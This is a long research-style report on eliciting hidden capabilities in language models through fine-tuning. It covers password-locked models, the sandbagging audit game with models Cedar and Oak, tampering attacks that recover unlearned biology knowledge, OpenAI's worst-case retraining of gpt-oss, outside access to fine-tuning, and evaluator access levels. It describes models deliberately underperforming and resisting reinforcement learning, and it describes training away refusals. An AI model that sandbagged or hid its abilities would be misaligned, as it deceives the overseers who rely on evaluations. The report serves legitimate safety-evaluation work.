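Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, sometimes with a single worked example. The best evidence comes from models in which researchers deliberately hid an ability, so they knew roughly how much there was to find. These experiments also suggest that outside testers could miss an ability by choosing the wrong training. Training a model on correct answers to the same kind of question usually revealed the hidden ability, but in one careful study, training a model to stop refusing revealed nothing.

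Removing refusals is only one part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model can answer every question and still score badly because the tester used a poor prompt or because the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so nobody can tell how accurately a test measures it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed what the model could do. The researchers then tried to reach that score by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

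They locked open-weight models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. On explaining mistakes in code, the models improved quickly but stayed well below their password score, probably because they couldn't imitate the example explanations well.

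Training on one subject often unlocked others. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the rest, even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password. This is encouraging for testers who have to train on harmless questions instead of hazardous ones. However, it worked only when the model had also been underperforming on the training questions. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little.

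When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote the example answers, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden ability, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. An outside tester has a similar problem if the model is more capable than the person writing the answers.

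The researchers also tried reinforcement learning. It recovered most of the hidden ability on both coding tasks but much less in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution.

Password-locking is a convenient stand-in for sandbagging, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as the usual testbed. But the lock may be unusually easy to undo, because researchers both install and remove it by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that learned the lock from the start of training. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still a small number.

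### When the model stops refusing but still hides an ability

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of unlocking such models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and training on correct answers. Methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Training against refusals was among the methods that recovered hidden performance, which would be encouraging for outside testers because they would most likely run this kind of training.

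A later study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners got a different result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" prepared five models and a "blue team" had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were Cedar, which imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task, and Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the blue team.

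In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work and could prompt the models and inspect their internal activity, but couldn't train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. The team had tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. For each task, it trained the model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by Claude Opus 4. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team caught it underperforming. The team ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking challenges. It finished with two of five models classified correctly. The researchers later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35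 percentage points.

Training on one example therefore recovered everything that both sandbagging models were hiding, but it also raised scores beyond that. Oak's score rose by only 13 points when the researchers gave it the password, so most of its gain from training must have come from something else. Training also raised an honest model's score by 10 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. On noughts and crosses, training took most of the models to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves from the example. The team also kept the best-scoring version of each model, which probably made all the gains look a little larger.

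Training the models not to refuse worked much less well. Their refusal rates quickly fell to nearly zero, but none of their test scores improved, and most declined. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies succeeded because their training data was often much closer to the test questions. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not with Oak.

A model that answers every question may therefore still be performing below its ability, and the usual check, comparing refusals before and after tuning, would miss this. Training on correct answers to similar questions is a better safeguard, but it conflicts with the earlier advice to keep the training data unrelated to the test, and the provider may reject the file if the subject is hazardous. The training method matters too. Jang and colleagues found that models trained to underperform could resist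 reinforcement learning, while supervised training on good answers quickly restored their abilities.

Nobody has shown that a commercial model hides abilities as selectively as Oak did. Taylor and colleagues tested only two such models in the main game, both built from the same version of Llama, so their results aren't enough to estimate how often a tester would be fooled.

### What fine-tuning predicts about prompts

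Most people who misuse a closed model can only prompt it. Testers therefore want to know whether a fine-tuned model's score is evidence of what a clever prompt might achieve, including prompts nobody has found yet.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompting methods and six methods that tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or altering its internal activity. The scores below are for WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would get 25%.

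| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Anyone who tested the RR model with these prompts would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of the subject. Tampering restored most of its original knowledge. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and every run used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates.

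The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models as a separate prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the researchers. So a fine-tuned score was usually a safe upper estimate of what prompts could achieve, though it could be far too high, as with the RR model.

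Milder tampering better predicted which models prompt attacks would work on. Removing weights and training on ordinary text both tended to have larger effects on models where prompt attacks were more successful. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the worst result that prompts could produce, the correlation was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering, a modest improvement. The link with the institute's secret attack was also weaker.

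The count of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it sounds because many of the models were closely related. The researchers took eight snapshots from each of eight training runs and added one public model. In a smaller experiment on refusals, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one method reliably predicted success with the other. All the models in both experiments came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the pattern might not hold for a large closed model.

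### How dangerous could OpenAI make its own model?

In August 2025, while preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI made the fullest attempt by a developer to find a model's limits. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The team imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA. Using the same training system that had taught the model to reason largely avoided the loss of reasoning that supervised tuning can cause. The team then used reinforcement learning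 to train the model on specialist material in each field, giving it a web browser for biology tasks and both a browser and a computer terminal for hacking tasks.

For comparison, the researchers tested three of the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested OpenAI's closed model o3, using a helpful-only version for the biology tests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

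In biology, the training greatly improved scores on some tests. The original gpt-oss scored zero on open questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the retrained model beat the expert benchmark of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. Overall, it was the strongest of the open-weight models, but it beat o3 on only one of the four main tests, by one point. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

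The training barely improved hacking performance. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of the longer simulated attacks without hints. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no alternative added more than four points.

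Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. In hacking, by contrast, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Specialist fine-tuning may therefore add less than expected to a model that has already had extensive training.

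OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion depends on how hard the team tried, and Wallace and colleagues concede that they had fairly little specialist data and simple tools. They didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

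### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on the method before it finished the work. One was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. For example, it asked OpenAI to train on biology data closer to the protocol test, and to report how many failures came from refusals and how many from lack of ability. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, while METR counted eight, including five of the urgent ones.

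The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

The review was also narrow. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says its conclusions didn't change. The review is good evidence that the method was reasonable, but it is not an independent repeat of the experiment.

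### What a fine-tuning customer lacks

An outside tester couldn't repeat OpenAI's experiment on a closed model through a fine-tuning API. The main differences are:

| | OpenAI's team | A fine-tuning customer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Specialist material in hazardous fields, with no provider to reject it | A file that the provider screens, probably most strictly in the fields the tester cares about |
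| Reinforcement learning | The company's own training system and a budget in the millions of dollars | A simpler version for one older model, o4-mini, with few settings to change |
| Tools | Practice with a live browser or terminal during training | Tools that the customer connects to the model after tuning |
| Starting point | A model that had almost stopped refusing | A model that still refuses, and a safety test designed to block versions that don't |

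These differences would all tend to make the customer's estimate too low. The shortfall might be small for a model like gpt-oss in biology, where most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, because a customer can connect a search tool to a tuned model. It could be much larger for a model that needs long practice with its tools. A customer who gets a low score can't tell which case applies.

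### Did the training reveal the ability or add it?

A model that scores higher after training on the subject of a test may have learned something new instead of revealing a hidden ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, because a model with the hidden ability can get the same score as a model without it, both before and after training.

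They propose measuring how much the model had to learn along the way. Before each training example, one can ask how surprised the model would be by the correct answer. The surprise, in bits, is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the model gives that answer, so an answer with a probability of 25% costs 2 bits and one with about 71% costs 0.5 bits. The measure, called excess description length, is:

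EDL = (total surprise over the n training examples) − n × (average surprise on new examples after training)

Suppose two models train on 100 examples, and both end up needing 0.5 bits for each new answer. The first needs 2 bits for each of the first four examples and 0.5 for each of the other 96, a total of 56 bits. At 0.5 bits each, 100 answers would take 50 bits, so its EDL is 56 − 50, or 6 bits. The second improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.5 over the whole set, for a total of about 125 bits and an EDL of about 75. The first model probably had the ability already and needed only a hint about what to do. If the answers were random, the EDL would be close to zero, because nothing the model memorised would help with new questions.

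*Bits That Count* tests the measure on several families of models and reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how much of the model can change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the untuned model and a fully tuned one. That few weights can't hold much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the ability was already there.

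A fine-tuning customer can't choose which weights to train. They could calculate the EDL only if the provider reported the model's loss on each example before training on it. A rough substitute is to repeat the job with different amounts of data. If the score jumps after ten examples and then stays level, the training probably brought out an ability the model already had. A slow climb over thousands of examples suggests that the training taught the model the ability.

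This rule can fail in both directions. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples to recover knowledge their models certainly had, while a single example taught the models in the auditing game how to win at noughts and crosses. The rule works best when the test questions are varied enough that no single example could give away the answers to many of them.

### Does it matter, if a misuser could train the model too?

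One reply to this problem is that it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or added it. If a tester can make a model dangerous with a small fine-tuning job, so can a criminal, and the harm to victims is the same either way. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a useful distinction between tests that estimate what a person could do with a model, including by retraining it, and tests that estimate what the model might do by itself if it had been hiding an ability.

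For the first purpose, the estimate should include abilities that fine-tuning adds. This was clearly the case in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because anyone would soon be able to retrain the model. The estimate is cautious only if the testers are at least as capable as the people they represent. Redwood Research thinks a large team of full-time testers could represent lone terrorists, but probably not the whole community of people who work on open-weight models, whose methods keep improving. An outside tester who runs a few small fine-tuning jobs can reasonably represent another customer with a similar budget, but would be a poor proxy for a government.

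For the second purpose, any ability that fine-tuning adds is an error. Redwood Research notes that training a model directly on a dangerous task may just teach it the task.

The reply assumes that misusers can fine-tune the model, so it also fails when they can only send prompts. The tester then has to find out whether the training revealed an ability or added it. Suppose a closed model scores 35% with the best known prompt and 60% after fine-tuning. If the model already had the ability behind the extra 25 points, somebody might one day find a prompt that brings it out, and 60% is a sensible warning. If the training added that ability, no ordinary prompt would bring it out, and 60% overstates what a misuser could get from the model.

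An outside tester who uses a public fine-tuning service usually meets this condition, since other customers can buy the same training. The condition fails once the provider closes the service, or if it exempts the tester from screening that would stop everyone else. It also fails if the tester tunes an older model and applies the result to a newer one that nobody outside the company can tune.

Even then, thieves who stole the newer model's weights could train it however they liked. Hossain and colleagues also note that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so people may soon be able to retrain a model of similar ability without stealing anything. That model could become more or less dangerous than the closed one, because it may have learned different things in pretraining.

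## Which closed models can outsiders still fine-tune, and on what terms?

Of the three leading American developers, only Google still lets any paying customer fine-tune a recent model. OpenAI has closed its service to new customers and will stop accepting new jobs from anyone on 6 January 2027. On 27 November 2026, Amazon was due to switch off the last copies of the only one of Anthropic's Claude models that its customers could fine-tune. No model still open to fine-tuning is its developer's strongest.

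The position on 5 December 2026 is as follows, except that the Microsoft row dates from May:

| Service | Newest tunable model | Model released | Type of tuning | Who can start a job | End date | Developer's strongest public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Supervised, preference | Existing customers who still use a tuned model | New jobs end 6 January 2027, tuned models 14 January | GPT-6 series |
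| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Supervised | Any customer | None in the release notes | Gemini 4 series |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Reinforcement | Any customer, as a preview | None in the release notes | Gemini 4 series |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reinforcement | Customers in a private preview | None given | GPT-6 series |
| Amazon | None (formerly Claude 3 Haiku) | March 2024 | Supervised | Nobody | Last region due to close 27 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

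Other companies have sold tuning too. Amazon, for example, has offered it for its own Nova models.

### OpenAI's shutdown

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also shut out organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, which would include a research group that tuned GPT-4o for a paper in 2025 and then stopped using it. It will accept its last jobs in January, and eight days later it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every tuned version of them. A tester who starts a job just before the deadline will have about a week to run the whole evaluation, which leaves little time for repeat runs and controls.

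OpenAI has probably already shut down two of the models that outsiders could fine-tune. Its *Model optimization* guide still lists o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised fine-tuning, but in August 2026 its *Deprecations* page gave 23 October as the shutdown date for both models and their tuned versions. That would leave no OpenAI model available for reinforcement fine-tuning.

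Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were due to end on the same day. Outsiders can therefore no longer repeat the 2023 experiments on the original models or run new tests on the tuned ones. From mid-January, the same will be true of the experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the evidence about closed OpenAI models will then be published results that only OpenAI could check.

OpenAI seems never to have let the public fine-tune a GPT-5 or GPT-6 model, and its guide lists none. In late 2025, after GPT-5's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' practices and listed only the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini as tunable at OpenAI. Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 on its own cloud, but only in a private preview that it warned might not be available to every subscriber.

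OpenAI's stated reasons were commercial. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email from the company telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones. OpenAI said that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passage doesn't mention safety. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and benefits if customers move away from tuning. The explanation is still plausible, because teaching a model a house style used to take a few hundred examples and a paragraph of instructions is now often enough.

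Safety may still have played a part. Screening is harder to justify for a service with few customers, and a harmful fine-tuning job that succeeded on a GPT-6 model would be more serious than one on GPT-4.1. Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no models to the service before it closes.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning for some of the same models on its own schedule. In early 2026, it extended training for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers and said that from April it would be the only company offering it. In 2025, Microsoft also promised to keep tuned models running after their base models retire. A tester who already had an account might therefore be able to work on GPT-4o after OpenAI has switched it off. New customers had to join by 31 March 2026, so someone starting now can't use this option.

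### Gemini is the main one left

Google has been expanding its tuning service while OpenAI closes its own. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite began with limited support in May, and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed in public preview in June. In *Allowlist request*, a customer from about that time asks Google for special access because only the older 2.5 models appeared in the tuning menu. On 19 October Google made supervised tuning generally available for both newer models and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, 79 days after that model's release.

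Reinforcement fine-tuning is in public preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* says customers can train with thinking set to minimal or high. This could matter a lot to a tester, because a Gemini model tends to lose its reasoning in supervised tuning, and a reinforcement job with high thinking might preserve it. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a model with its refusals removed.

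No Gemini 4 model can be tuned, as far as the release notes show. Google made four (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) generally available between 13 October and 18 November 2026, and none of the announcements mentions tuning. Google may still add tuning later, as it did for the Flash models weeks or months after their release.

The more significant gap in tuning access may be among Google's larger models. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's comparison listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model it was then assessing, as one that customers could tune. The 2026 release notes have no tuning entry for any later Pro model. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer running a service on a tuned 2.5 Pro says the model will be shut down on 17 October 2026 and asks whether Google plans to offer tuning for any newer Pro model. If that date held, outsiders have lost the last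 large Gemini model they could tune.

All of this is on Google Cloud, which is aimed at businesses. Google's simpler service for developers, the Gemini API, stopped offering tunable models in May 2025. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, which reported the change, said the company hoped to bring tuning back.

### The end of Claude 3 Haiku

Claude 3 Haiku was the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune in late 2025, and it was already old and small. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* explains that Amazon stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs as soon as it moves a model to "Legacy" status, well before the model shuts down. Claude 3 Haiku became Legacy in Amazon's main regions, including most of the United States and Europe, on 10 March 2026 and shut down there on 10 September. It stayed available longer in a few other regions, and was due to shut down in the last of them, in Canada,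 on 27 November.

In practice, testers therefore had until March, not September. Sawers wrote in May that Anthropic still offered tuning through Amazon, but that conflicts with AWS's dates for every major region. The claim may have remained technically true in another region until October. With Haiku gone, outsiders probably have no Claude model left to tune.

AWS also warns that existing customers may lose access to a Legacy model if they don't use it for 15 days. A researcher who tuned Haiku in February and then spent three weeks having experts grade the answers could have lost access to the model during the grading.

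### How far behind are the tunable models?

The gap between the best public models and the ones outsiders could fine-tune used to be small. In August 2024, about three months after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI opened it to fine-tuning by developers on every paid tier. GPT-4o was then OpenAI's best public model, so outside testers could measure the model that the public was worried about.

GPT-4.1 is almost 20 months old. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which is also its recommended replacement for GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. OpenAI therefore expects a model at the cheap end of its current range to do GPT-4.1's work. GPT-5, which outsiders could never fine-tune, shuts down at OpenAI on 11 December 2026, before the older, tunable GPT-4.1.

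At Google the gap is three months and one generation, which is much better. But the tunable models come from the smaller, faster Flash line, and a Flash model can't substitute for the strongest Gemini on the hardest questions.

An old model's score is mainly useful as a rough lower bound for newer models. Suppose GPT-4.1, with its refusals removed, correctly answers 60% of a set of difficult virology questions. A GPT-6 model would very likely do at least as well, unless OpenAI has since removed such material from its pretraining data, so the result is a useful warning. If GPT-4.1 scored 20%, the tester would learn almost nothing about GPT-6. Models have also improved most since 2025 in the abilities that people worry about most, such as carrying out a long attack on a computer network.

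### A gap in scores may only reflect a gap in access

It would be convenient if outside testers could tune one model from each developer, run the same test, and publish a ranking. The ranking would be close to meaningless at present. Imagine three developers whose strongest models would all score 80% if they never refused:

| Developer | Strongest model, if it never refused | What outsiders can tune | Published score |
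|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | A large model that is 20 months old | 40% |
| B | 80% | A small recent model, tested without reasoning | 60% |
| C | 80% | Nothing | None |

These numbers are invented, but the three situations resemble those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. B stands out only because it has given outsiders better access, but a reader of the published scores would conclude that its models are the most dangerous and might forget about C altogether. If journalists or regulators took such a ranking seriously, B would also have a reason to stop selling fine-tuning.

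The models differ in more than age and size. OpenAI and Google train in different ways, so the same file may remove refusals more completely on one service than on the other. Fine-tuning can also greatly reduce Gemini 3.8 Flash's tendency to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1 was never trained to reason this way, so it doesn't have that problem. The two companies also screen differently, and the stricter provider's model may score lower even if it knows just as much.

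A comparison of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash is more reliable because they come from the same developer and product line, and customers can now tune both in the same way on the same service. If the tuned 3.8 scores 12 points higher on a test of hazardous biology, it is most likely more capable in that area. The tester would still have to check that both models refuse about equally often after tuning, and that either both or neither reason before answering.

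For models from different developers, a tester can compare each model's score on hazardous questions with its score on harmless ones in a related subject. Suppose two tuned models score 70% and 50% on ordinary graduate biology, and 60% and 40% on questions about dangerous pathogens. The gap is 20 points on both tests, so it gives no reason to think that either developer has been less careful with hazardous knowledge. If the weaker model had scored 58% on the pathogen questions, that would be higher than its general ability suggests and worth reporting regardless of the two models' ages. The adjustment is crude because it assumes that tuning lowers both scores equally and that the two tests are about equally hard. Testers also can't use it on models whose developers don't sell tuning.

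### Can an open-weight model stand in for a closed one?

Open-weight models have none of these access problems. According to the Future of Life Institute, by late 2025 Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai had released the weights of their leading models, and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released the weights of less capable ones. A tester can remove the refusals from any of these models without asking permission, repeat the process many times, and inspect the model's internals afterwards.

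AWS has stopped hosting Claude 3 Haiku and will stop hosting Llama 3 8B Instruct in March 2027, but anyone who has downloaded the Llama weights can keep using them. Several of the experiments on tampering and unlearning used this Llama model, so they will remain repeatable long after the experiments on GPT-4 have become impossible to check.

Testers can tune an open-weight model to study the method cheaply before paying to tune a closed one. For example, they can measure how much accuracy a model usually loses in a small supervised job and how much the score varies between runs. Tuning an open-weight model can also show what anyone can already do with a freely available model. If the tuned model gives expert-level help with a dangerous task, a slightly lower score for a closed model is not very reassuring, because a criminal would use the open-weight model instead.

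An open-weight model can't show what a particular closed model knows, because the two may have learned from different data. Even an open-weight model from the same company can be a poor guide. After OpenAI intensively retrained gpt-oss, it performed about as well as the closed o3 in biology but worse in hacking. Someone who had used it to estimate o3's abilities would have been roughly right about biology and too low on hacking, with no way of knowing which estimate was accurate.

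A more promising use is calibration. The tester takes an open-weight model and measures it twice, once with full control over the training and once under the restrictions a fine-tuning customer faces (few settings, an adapter, no reasoning in the training data). If the first method gives 70% and the second 58%, the restrictions lower that model's score by about 12 points, and a closed model's score from the same kind of job is probably too low as well. The right correction may be different for the closed model, particularly if it is much larger. But applying the estimate would be better than reporting the closed model's score uncorrected, and repeating the comparison on several open-weight models would show how much the correction varies.

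### What the tester risks

Providers' policies generally forbid customers from bypassing safety measures, and deliberately training away a model's refusals would probably count. The most likely penalty is losing the account, which may hold every tuned model from the project. The tester would then have only the answers they had saved.

Other people may lose access too. In November 2026 Google Cloud introduced labels that let a company attach an anonymous identifier to each of its users' requests. Google said this would help trace a violation to one person and so help prevent enforcement against an entire Google Cloud project. Without the labels, a doctoral student who tests hazardous questions from a laboratory's shared project could get everyone's work suspended. Using a separate project for the evaluation seems an obvious precaution, although Google could still act against the whole organisation.

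Cost is a smaller concern. Running a tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much as running the original. Microsoft's cloud pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once it has cost $5,000, but if the customer resumes the job, its cost has no further limit.

The safest course is to get written permission first. Zhan and colleagues, for example, did their 2023 work on GPT-4 as part of a testing project with OpenAI. But a company can refuse permission, take months to answer, or attach conditions about publication. Bug-bounty programmes also give permission, but they suit this purpose badly because they typically pay for a specific way past a safeguard, often under a confidentiality agreement, while the tester wants to measure an ability and publish the result.

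Two programmes on Google Cloud give vetted organisations access to less restricted models, though only for cybersecurity. Organisations that Google approves under its Fairwind Program can use a "permissive" version of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified organisations use four models, up to Claude Opus 5, without the default restrictions on dual-use tasks (those useful to both attackers and defenders). For measuring hacking ability, either programme would probably be better than fine-tuning an older model, because the tester gets a much stronger model without the side effects of training. However, the company decides whether an evaluation counts as defensive work, and these versions may still refuse the most dangerous requests. Google Cloud's 2026 release notes list no equivalent for biology.

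### Legal protection for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms and enforcement methods AI companies use to deter misuse also discourage honest safety research. Some researchers feared suspension or legal action if they did this work or published it. Longpre and colleagues considered companies' own researcher-access programmes an inadequate substitute because the companies choose who takes part.

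"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect those researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for them or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. The second commitment matters more for fine-tuning, because a company can end an outside tester's project by closing the account and so rarely needs to sue.

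One objection is that anyone can claim to be acting in good faith, including someone who simply wants a model without refusals. Disclosure rules help to some extent, since a criminal is unlikely to register a study in advance and report the results to the company. But the problem is harder with fine-tuning than with ordinary prompting, because the research produces a working model that answers harmful requests. A company might reasonably ask the tester to limit who can use the model and to delete it afterwards, and the company can check both because the model never leaves its servers.

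The verification programmes for cybersecurity give approved customers some of this freedom, but the company still chooses whom to approve, which Longpre and colleagues objected to. A full safe harbour would help outside testers more, but it wouldn't oblige a provider to let a fine-tuning job through screening or to sell fine-tuning at all. A researcher studying Claude Fable 5.2 could have complete legal protection and still be unable to fine-tune it.

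## Can this route replace the access that developers grant to evaluators?

A fine-tuning API can't replace the access that developers grant to chosen evaluators. Customers can fine-tune a model only after its release, and no developer currently lets them fine-tune its strongest model. But the API lets outsiders measure a model without the developer choosing the tester or approving the report, and other people can repeat the work. The arrangements evaluators had in 2025 and 2026 were weakest on those points.

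### What a developer can grant

A developer could use several methods to save an evaluator from having to fine-tune a model through the customer API. The simplest is to provide a helpful-only model, so the evaluator only has to ask questions. The developer can also switch off the output filters, which could otherwise block even a helpful-only model's answers.

Unscreened fine-tuning lets evaluators train the model on any data, including material on hazardous subjects that the developer would reject if a customer submitted it. Evaluators can also work inside the company, where they may see internal models, documents and test results.

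Charnock and colleagues sort model access by how much of the model's workings the evaluator can reach. Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some limited use of the internals, such as seeing the probability of each token or training the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal state.

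In this scheme, a helpful-only model counts as black-box access, the shallowest level, and unfiltered fine-tuning counts as grey-box. The outside tester's method is therefore roundabout, because the tester trains a model, under screening, to imitate a helpful-only model that the developer could provide as black-box access. The levels have little to do with danger, since a helpful-only version of the newest model could do more harm in the wrong hands than a fine-tuned copy of an old one.

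Charnock and colleagues then combine model access with information and time into three access levels. Each level includes the model access from the one above it in the table:

| Level | Model access it adds | Information about the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model before release, versions from during training, a helpful-only version, its written reasoning, filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 working days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
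| AL2 (grey-box) | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, the filters' verdicts | Substantial | At least 20 working days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full internal state, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training formula, full access to the filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 working days | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

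They think developers could offer AL2 today, because the remaining security risks are manageable. They cite OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning on custom data in 2023 as one precedent. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The three levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which companies must provide if they sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code fills in details that the EU's AI Act leaves open. Appropriate access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues believe these standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The code doesn't list which kinds of access meet each standard, so they inferred this from its other clauses and from what companies had already done. They concede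 that other readings are possible.

For helpful-only models, Charnock and colleagues base their reading on a clause about monitoring after release. They say it requires signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the model's written reasoning. They argue that evaluators probably need the same versions for a full risk assessment, since the security risks and costs would be similar. That seems reasonable, but "fewest" doesn't mean "none", so a company could arguably comply even if its least restricted version still refused a third of the virology questions.

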